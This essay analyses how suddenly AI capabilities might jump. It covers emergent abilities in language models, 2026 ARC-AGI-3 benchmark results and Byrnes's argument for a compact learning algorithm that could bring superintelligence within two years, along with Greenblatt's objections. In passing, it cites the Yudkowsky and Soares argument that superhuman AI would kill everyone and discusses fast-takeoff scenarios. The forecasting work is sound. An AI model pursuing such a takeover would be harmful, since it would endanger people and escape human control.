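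The growth of AI models so far is a rough test of whether an increase in size can push one AI past a threshold and far ahead of the rest. Going by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, the number of parameters tripled more than six times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Each tripling was about as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, but none left every other AI as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. Six triplings in a row would fail to do so less than 2% of the time if each had an even chance of succeeding, but about 74% of the time if each had one chance in twenty. This is evidence that such thresholds aren't common, but it hardly counts against a rare one.

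Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and say this requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, however long that takes. This conclusion does not depend on thresholds, which they use instead to argue for acting early. Hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon, they write, and two days to go the rest of the way, so waiting until AI is visibly close to human ability could leave very little time. The hominin analogy is therefore less important to their case than it was to Yudkowsky's in 2008, and rejecting it completely would still leave most of the book's argument unanswered.

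### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have looked for thresholds directly in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size. Wei and colleagues found dozens of such cases.

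Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases were scored with one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from about 11% to about 60%.

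| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scores in the left-hand column could rise steadily as models grew, while those in the right-hand column stayed near zero and then shot up. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, most of the jump disappeared. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough measure.

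This was an important correction for predicting abilities, because it showed that a better measure can reveal progress before the jump. The jump is still real for people who use the model. Ten-digit arithmetic is a clear example of a threshold effect, because a single wrong digit can make the answer useless, as when it sends a bank transfer to the wrong account. The human rise could look sudden for the same reason, since a mission that nearly reaches the Moon still fails.

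By 2025 and 2026, the most striking jumps in performance came more from changes in method than from size. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how language models did on the foundation's first test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles from 2019. The models grew enormously over the next five years but hardly improved on the test. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, began to solve the puzzles. According to the paper, models without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026. Enlarging the models was not enough, which is a problem for the simplest version of the scaling argument. But the reasoning models were built on large language models, so size may still have been necessary.

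### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, produced the steepest rise so far. It consists of small video games that an AI has never seen. Each turn, the AI receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one of a few actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the AI to combine what it learned in the earlier ones. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it.

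The table gives the best-known results on the games that the foundation keeps private. The adapted setup lets a model keep more of its earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
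| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in May. The standard score therefore rose from under 1% to over 60% in about four months. At its latest growth rate, METR's time horizon only slightly more than doubles in that time. The Opus 5 score comes from Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, and the November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

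The scoring rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model's score on a level is the square of its efficiency, which is the number of actions a good human player took divided by the number the model took. A model that takes five times as many actions as the human scores 4%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64%. The foundation also stops a run when the model has used about five times as many actions as the human, so a model that would have solved every level with six times as many would score zero.

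Schaeffer and colleagues warned about this kind of measure, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the rise. The ARC Prize foundation writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AIs to solve games first and become efficient later. The results were closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. So there seems to be a threshold within each game, at the point where the model understands the rules.

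### A threshold in the test

The larger problem is how the standard setup handles memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After every move, the test software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its actions and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows only about 42 pictures of the grid, and a single level can take 50 moves.

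OpenAI changed both settings so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48%. The model's parameters had not changed, so this part of the improvement came from a threshold in the test.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies because it uses no features specific to one provider. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes. That is reasonable to test, but the human players did not forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapted setup is better for comparing AI with people.

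Other software can raise the scores even more. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write their theory of each game as a computer program. The software checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, scores on the public games rose from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could already understand unfamiliar games but needed help using what they knew.

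ARC Prize has good reason to distrust results like these, because anyone who designs software after seeing the public games can build human insight into it. In the foundation's own trials, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The *Schema* results are strong evidence that the standard setup hides ability, but they don't show how much of that ability would carry over to different kinds of games.

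### A threshold in ability

Memory does not explain the whole rise, because later models did far better in either setup. In the same standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. When the models could keep their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. OpenAI released the two models within months of each other, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change".

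Results at different levels of reasoning effort help separate the two causes. In the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. In the adapted setup, which gave Astra a working memory of the game, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. Extra reasoning made up for only part of the loss when Astra lacked that memory.

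This quite closely resembles the missing piece that Yudkowsky and Soares described. They named memory as one thing that might be holding AI back, and restoring it took Astra from a mediocre result to a nearly perfect one. But it worked that well only because memory was all that Astra, already a strong model, still lacked. The same kind of change brought Sol to 38.3%, which suggests that Sol lacked other things too.

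It is harder to tell whether Astra's improvement was general. ARC-AGI-3 was a new test, and developers had a strong incentive to work on it once it existed. The foundation suspects that models had learned its earlier puzzles from training data, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours without being told it. Practice on invented games could likewise explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the jump fits Christiano's account of features that improve abruptly when people start working on them. However, the private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help.

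Another test suggests that the ability extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, from August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules that give the player few lives. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at the highest effort without any special software. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its ability to model new situations would be. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks. ARC Prize makes a similar point about ARC-AGI-3, in which every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

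Other companies soon caught up with OpenAI on this test. By early December, Faisal reports, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 97.5% in its adapted setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Humans have kept their lead over chimpanzees for as long as humans have existed, whereas OpenAI's lead lasted about three months at most. Even a real threshold can fail to give a lasting advantage if several companies are close to it and can learn from one another's products.

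The best results also don't seem to come from a single discovery. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an openly available model on one graphics card with no internet access. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, compressed the model to fit the card and trained it further on records of earlier runs. Frieder credits the combination rather than any one part. When Zeng and colleagues removed each main part of *Schema* in turn, scores on the ten longest games fell from 72.9% to between 52.4% and 62.3%, so every part helped but none accounted for most of the result.

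As in Yudkowsky's 2008 account of hominins, many separate improvements added up to a sudden rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that had seemed almost impossible for AI six months earlier. Yet the same models' time horizon, the length of software tasks they could complete, grew fairly steadily. Whether progress looked sudden therefore depended on which measure a forecaster watched.

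## The claim that intelligence has a simple core

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from many separate improvements, and most forecasters expect later progress to come the same way. Steven Byrnes expects a single discovery to matter far more. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that human intelligence comes from one fairly compact learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that language models lack it. ("Foom" is old slang for a very sudden takeoff.) Once someone gets such an algorithm to do anything impressive, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, within two years.

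### From the brain to an algorithm

Of the arguments now in use, this is the closest to the hominin analogy. Its steps are:

1. The design of the human brain fits in the genome, which is small.
2. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
3. That one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.
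4. So a compact and general learning algorithm exists.
5. Nobody has found it yet, and language models lack it.

Byrnes thinks the algorithm is mainly in the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and learns by much the same method everywhere. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do. Byrnes points out that a complete theory could be run as a program that would see, talk and do science, whereas the existing simulations have no practical use today.

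The third step, which Byrnes's story of Ev also illustrates, is the strongest, but the first is weaker than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the essay that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model. Thirty pages hold perhaps 90,000 characters, and the human genome, at 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, is about 8,000 times larger. Language models therefore easily pass the same test of simplicity, so the size of the genome is no reason to think they lack the core.

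The second step creates a problem for the conclusion. Chimpanzees have a cortex too, so if little changed after the split, they have nearly all of the algorithm, yet they don't farm. Size, wiring and accumulated culture must then explain much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Byrnes could reply that he expects the same pattern in AI, where a method looks unimportant until some small change makes it powerful. One reader of the essay suggested that even rats may have all the fundamental insights. On this view, getting from a rat's brain to a human's took evolution a long time because of problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood, whereas a programmer could enlarge a model by changing one number and buying more chips. But this is the hominin analogy again, so it faces the same objections about selection and culture.

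Byrnes says he will not argue for the last step. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people do things like this without "angels" assigning the tasks, and he does not think language models ever will.

### Two years and a graphics card

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He measures takeoff from the point when this AI becomes clearly relevant, for instance by helping with AI research or opening up large new markets. From there he expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects this stage to last at most two years, which is enough time for a team of 15 to do 30 person-years of work. At the fastest, a single training run might take the AI from clear relevance to superintelligence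 in the same week.

He also thinks that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI, as well as to run it. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he allows.

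This figure is extremely low. Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain does while growing up is 50 times higher, and Davidson and Houlden's figure for the first AI able to automate research is 500,000 times higher. Byrnes bases his figure on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. Much of his scenario depends on the figure being this low. If training takes so little compute, a small group needs no investors and no early product, and tens of thousands of people around the world could do the same once they knew how.

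Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate at which AI improves equals the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. In the models of automated research, recalcitrance is high, but AIs doing research supply so much effort that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low for the new kind of AI, so an ordinary amount of human effort will be enough for fast progress. His argument therefore doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He differs from Yudkowsky on this point because he thinks that an AI good enough to redesign itself would already have the general ability that people should worry about.

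### Why language models would be an exception

Language models took years and enormous sums to become as useful as they are, which seems to count against a two-year jump. Byrnes answers that their path was unusual because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation quickly gives a model what people already know, but it also limits the model to roughly that knowledge, and he thinks it is unclear how to make the model much better after that.

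By contrast, Byrnes expects a system that learned from scratch to progress as AlphaZero did from random play. Getting such programs to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making them far better than any human took very little more research. He expects the same pattern because anything that could stop the new AI short of superintelligence would probably also have stopped it from reaching human level.

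Byrnes thinks people learn from one another differently from how language models learn from text. If Alice hears something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, while a language model in training learns to produce the same words in the same context. He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language created by children who had not grown up with one. He says a model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammar.

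The ceiling is higher than it sounds, because each person knows only a tiny part of what people know collectively. A model that had absorbed most of that knowledge could find connections nobody had noticed, even without any new kind of idea.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt accepts that AI could greatly exceed human ability, and he does not assume that language models will lead all the way to superintelligence. But he objects that simple ideas can take a long time to get right. By his account, language models have a simple core, and developers still needed many years of research to build the present ones. He thinks the brain is considerably more complicated.

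Greenblatt expects weak versions of a new method to come first and to need far more computation than a brain, perhaps a thousand times what a brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. On his view, someone with a large cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes expects researchers to find the easy savings in computation earlier, while the method still seems unimportant. Greenblatt's order of events looks more likely, because early versions of a technology are usually wasteful and companies that already own huge data centres would have strong reason to try a wasteful method that worked.

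Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, partly because programmers got fairly good results early by using human games and rules of thumb. Even for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, the top of the range was not trivial to cross. Greenblatt estimated that ten times as much computation improved such a program by two to four standard deviations of human ability, so going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

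If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 30- to 300-fold increase takes about one and a half to two and a half years, and a 40,000-fold increase takes about four and a half. But these delays apply only if compute is scarce. 40,000 times Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP is 8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 40 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and the largest companies already have the chips for that. So the dispute about Go matters much less than how much compute the first human-level version needs.

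Greenblatt also argues that developers could combine a new method with imitation. An early version that was too weak alone could still become useful after extensive training on human data, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks the combination would do harm. He says Alice would understand less if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever she heard. Greenblatt replied that developers only need some way to benefit from the data, whether or not a brain could use it. That seems right, because developers would try many ways of combining the two and would need only one to work.

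Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests a different future from the one in the essay. In that future, language models would first automate a lot of human work, and a new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computation.

### One discovery or twenty

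Another participant in the discussion argued against Byrnes on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that each help a little. If there are 20 parts, which the genome certainly has room for, a few might be enough for a clearly relevant AI, and finding the others could take years.

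A reader replied that people copying a design need not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved steam engines step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes answered that an AI with parts missing would do nothing beyond what language models can do, so it would not yet count as relevant.

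That answer keeps the estimate but changes its starting point. As language models improve, a new method has to be more capable before it can do anything they can't. By late 2026 it would have to outdo systems that finish week-long software tasks. Getting from there to superintelligence may well take little research, but that is increasingly weak evidence of how sudden the change would be for a world already used to very capable AI.

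Researchers may also have found the core already. One commenter noted that several designs quite different from the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gain comes from scale. If so, a simple core exists and has gradually had much of its effect already.

### What improved language models

During this exchange Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. Byrnes later gave his answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and in July 2026 he added a note about it to *Foom & Doom 1*. Many people believe that language models improved by many orders of magnitude through a long series of inventions. If every new method needs such a series, Byrnes's 30 person-years are far too few.

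Byrnes thinks the belief is misleading. He lists the usual estimates of three- or fourfold gains a year mainly to dispute that they measure improvements in training algorithms. His main evidence is from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

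Much of the difference arises because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose it is N times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. A forecaster comparing the two designs would record another tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had invented a better algorithm after 2018. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since then, or about 30% a year.

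He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about a 600th of the cost. He roughly guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in the saving, better learning algorithms for 5, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Because his new AI would not depend on human data, only the gains from learning algorithms and from fitting the software to the chips have a counterpart there, for a combined factor of 12.5.

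Byrnes concludes that researchers get near the limit of a given method fairly quickly. He calls the evidence weak because it comes from one technology. He could also have used Ngo's point that an idea can become more powerful the longer it goes unnoticed. However, a large industry still took seven years to achieve a 12.5-fold gain. Byrnes expects faster work on the new method because each experiment would take so little computing power, which again depends on the graphics card.

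### Whether a new method would continue the trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AGI may not be far off even if it needs something other than language models. He is responding to people such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who say that it does, and many of whose readers conclude that AGI must be far off. His reasons are also relevant to Byrnes.

He estimates the wait for a new method with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a chance of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of lasting another *b* years. Language models are about nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance that something equally important replaces them within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, it gives 25% within about five years, so someone who accepted Byrnes's case could not count on a long wait.

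Alexander expects the change to a new method to be undramatic. He argues that researchers turned to new methods when more computation stopped improving the results of old ones. If language models stop improving, he predicts a few months of confusion while the leading companies try existing ideas. He then expects one of those ideas to work and progress to continue from the same point at about the same speed.

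The history of AI partly supports him. Models that reason at length before answering used a new method, which changed the slope of the trend in time horizons but didn't cause a sudden jump. But he assumes that the next method will turn computation into ability at about the same rate as the last. He also notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up, and that next time the data centres will already exist. Those data centres would make the jump larger for a method as efficient as the one Byrnes has in mind, because a company that could train a human-level AI with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have thousands of times that much computation available on the first day.

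### New mathematics and the ceiling

Byrnes argued that a powerful algorithm might exist even though nobody had found it, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes wrote that the problem was evidently hard, but that its proof need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

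On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

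Other results followed within two weeks. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier reported in November. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, which the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described, on the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old question asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not.

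If the ceiling means that language models cannot discover things nobody knew, these results disprove it. The matrix result even went against what most of the field believed. Byrnes could correctly say that the models no longer just imitate, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The results therefore don't show how far imitation alone would have got. But in 2025 he predicted that language models would not reach superintelligence even with this extra training, so he can't count it as the new method he was waiting for.

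A weaker version of the ceiling survives, which might apply to ideas rather than results. Suppose a proof takes 30 moves, all of them familiar to mathematicians. A model that gets each move right 60% of the time succeeds about once in 4.5 million attempts, and one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds about once in five. Training could therefore let a model solve a famous problem it previously had almost no chance of solving, without teaching it any new concept.

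Some of the evidence fits this. In August 2026, Anthropic said that a result Claude had reached after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis showed that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the November proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

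The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes this remark and adds that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such ideas. If mathematicians find such ideas in it, even the weaker version of the ceiling claim will be hard to defend.

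Williams also suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. That would be consistent with the position of Byrnes, whose test was founding a company. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own office work is some evidence for this limit, since no model met the standard it expects of employees. However, GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against it.

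Alpöge's proof does not support Byrnes's hope of elegance so far. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A shorter proof may exist, since Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The invariant subspace paper is a better example for Byrnes, because good mathematicians missed its five-page proof for decades. AI researchers could have missed a compact learning algorithm in the same way, but one short proof is not evidence that intelligence has a simple core.

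The five-page paper counts against another part of his argument. Byrnes expected language models to help with the search for a new method only as ordinary research tools, not as independent researchers. If a simple core exists and is anything like a short, surprising piece of mathematics, a language model now has a fair chance of finding it. No proof checker can confirm that a learning algorithm is general, so someone would have to train it and test it. By Byrnes's estimate, though, each trial would take little compute, and an AI company could run thousands at once. The discovery would then probably happen inside a company with large data centres and automated researchers, rather than in an obscure small group, and it would speed up a takeoff that had already begun.
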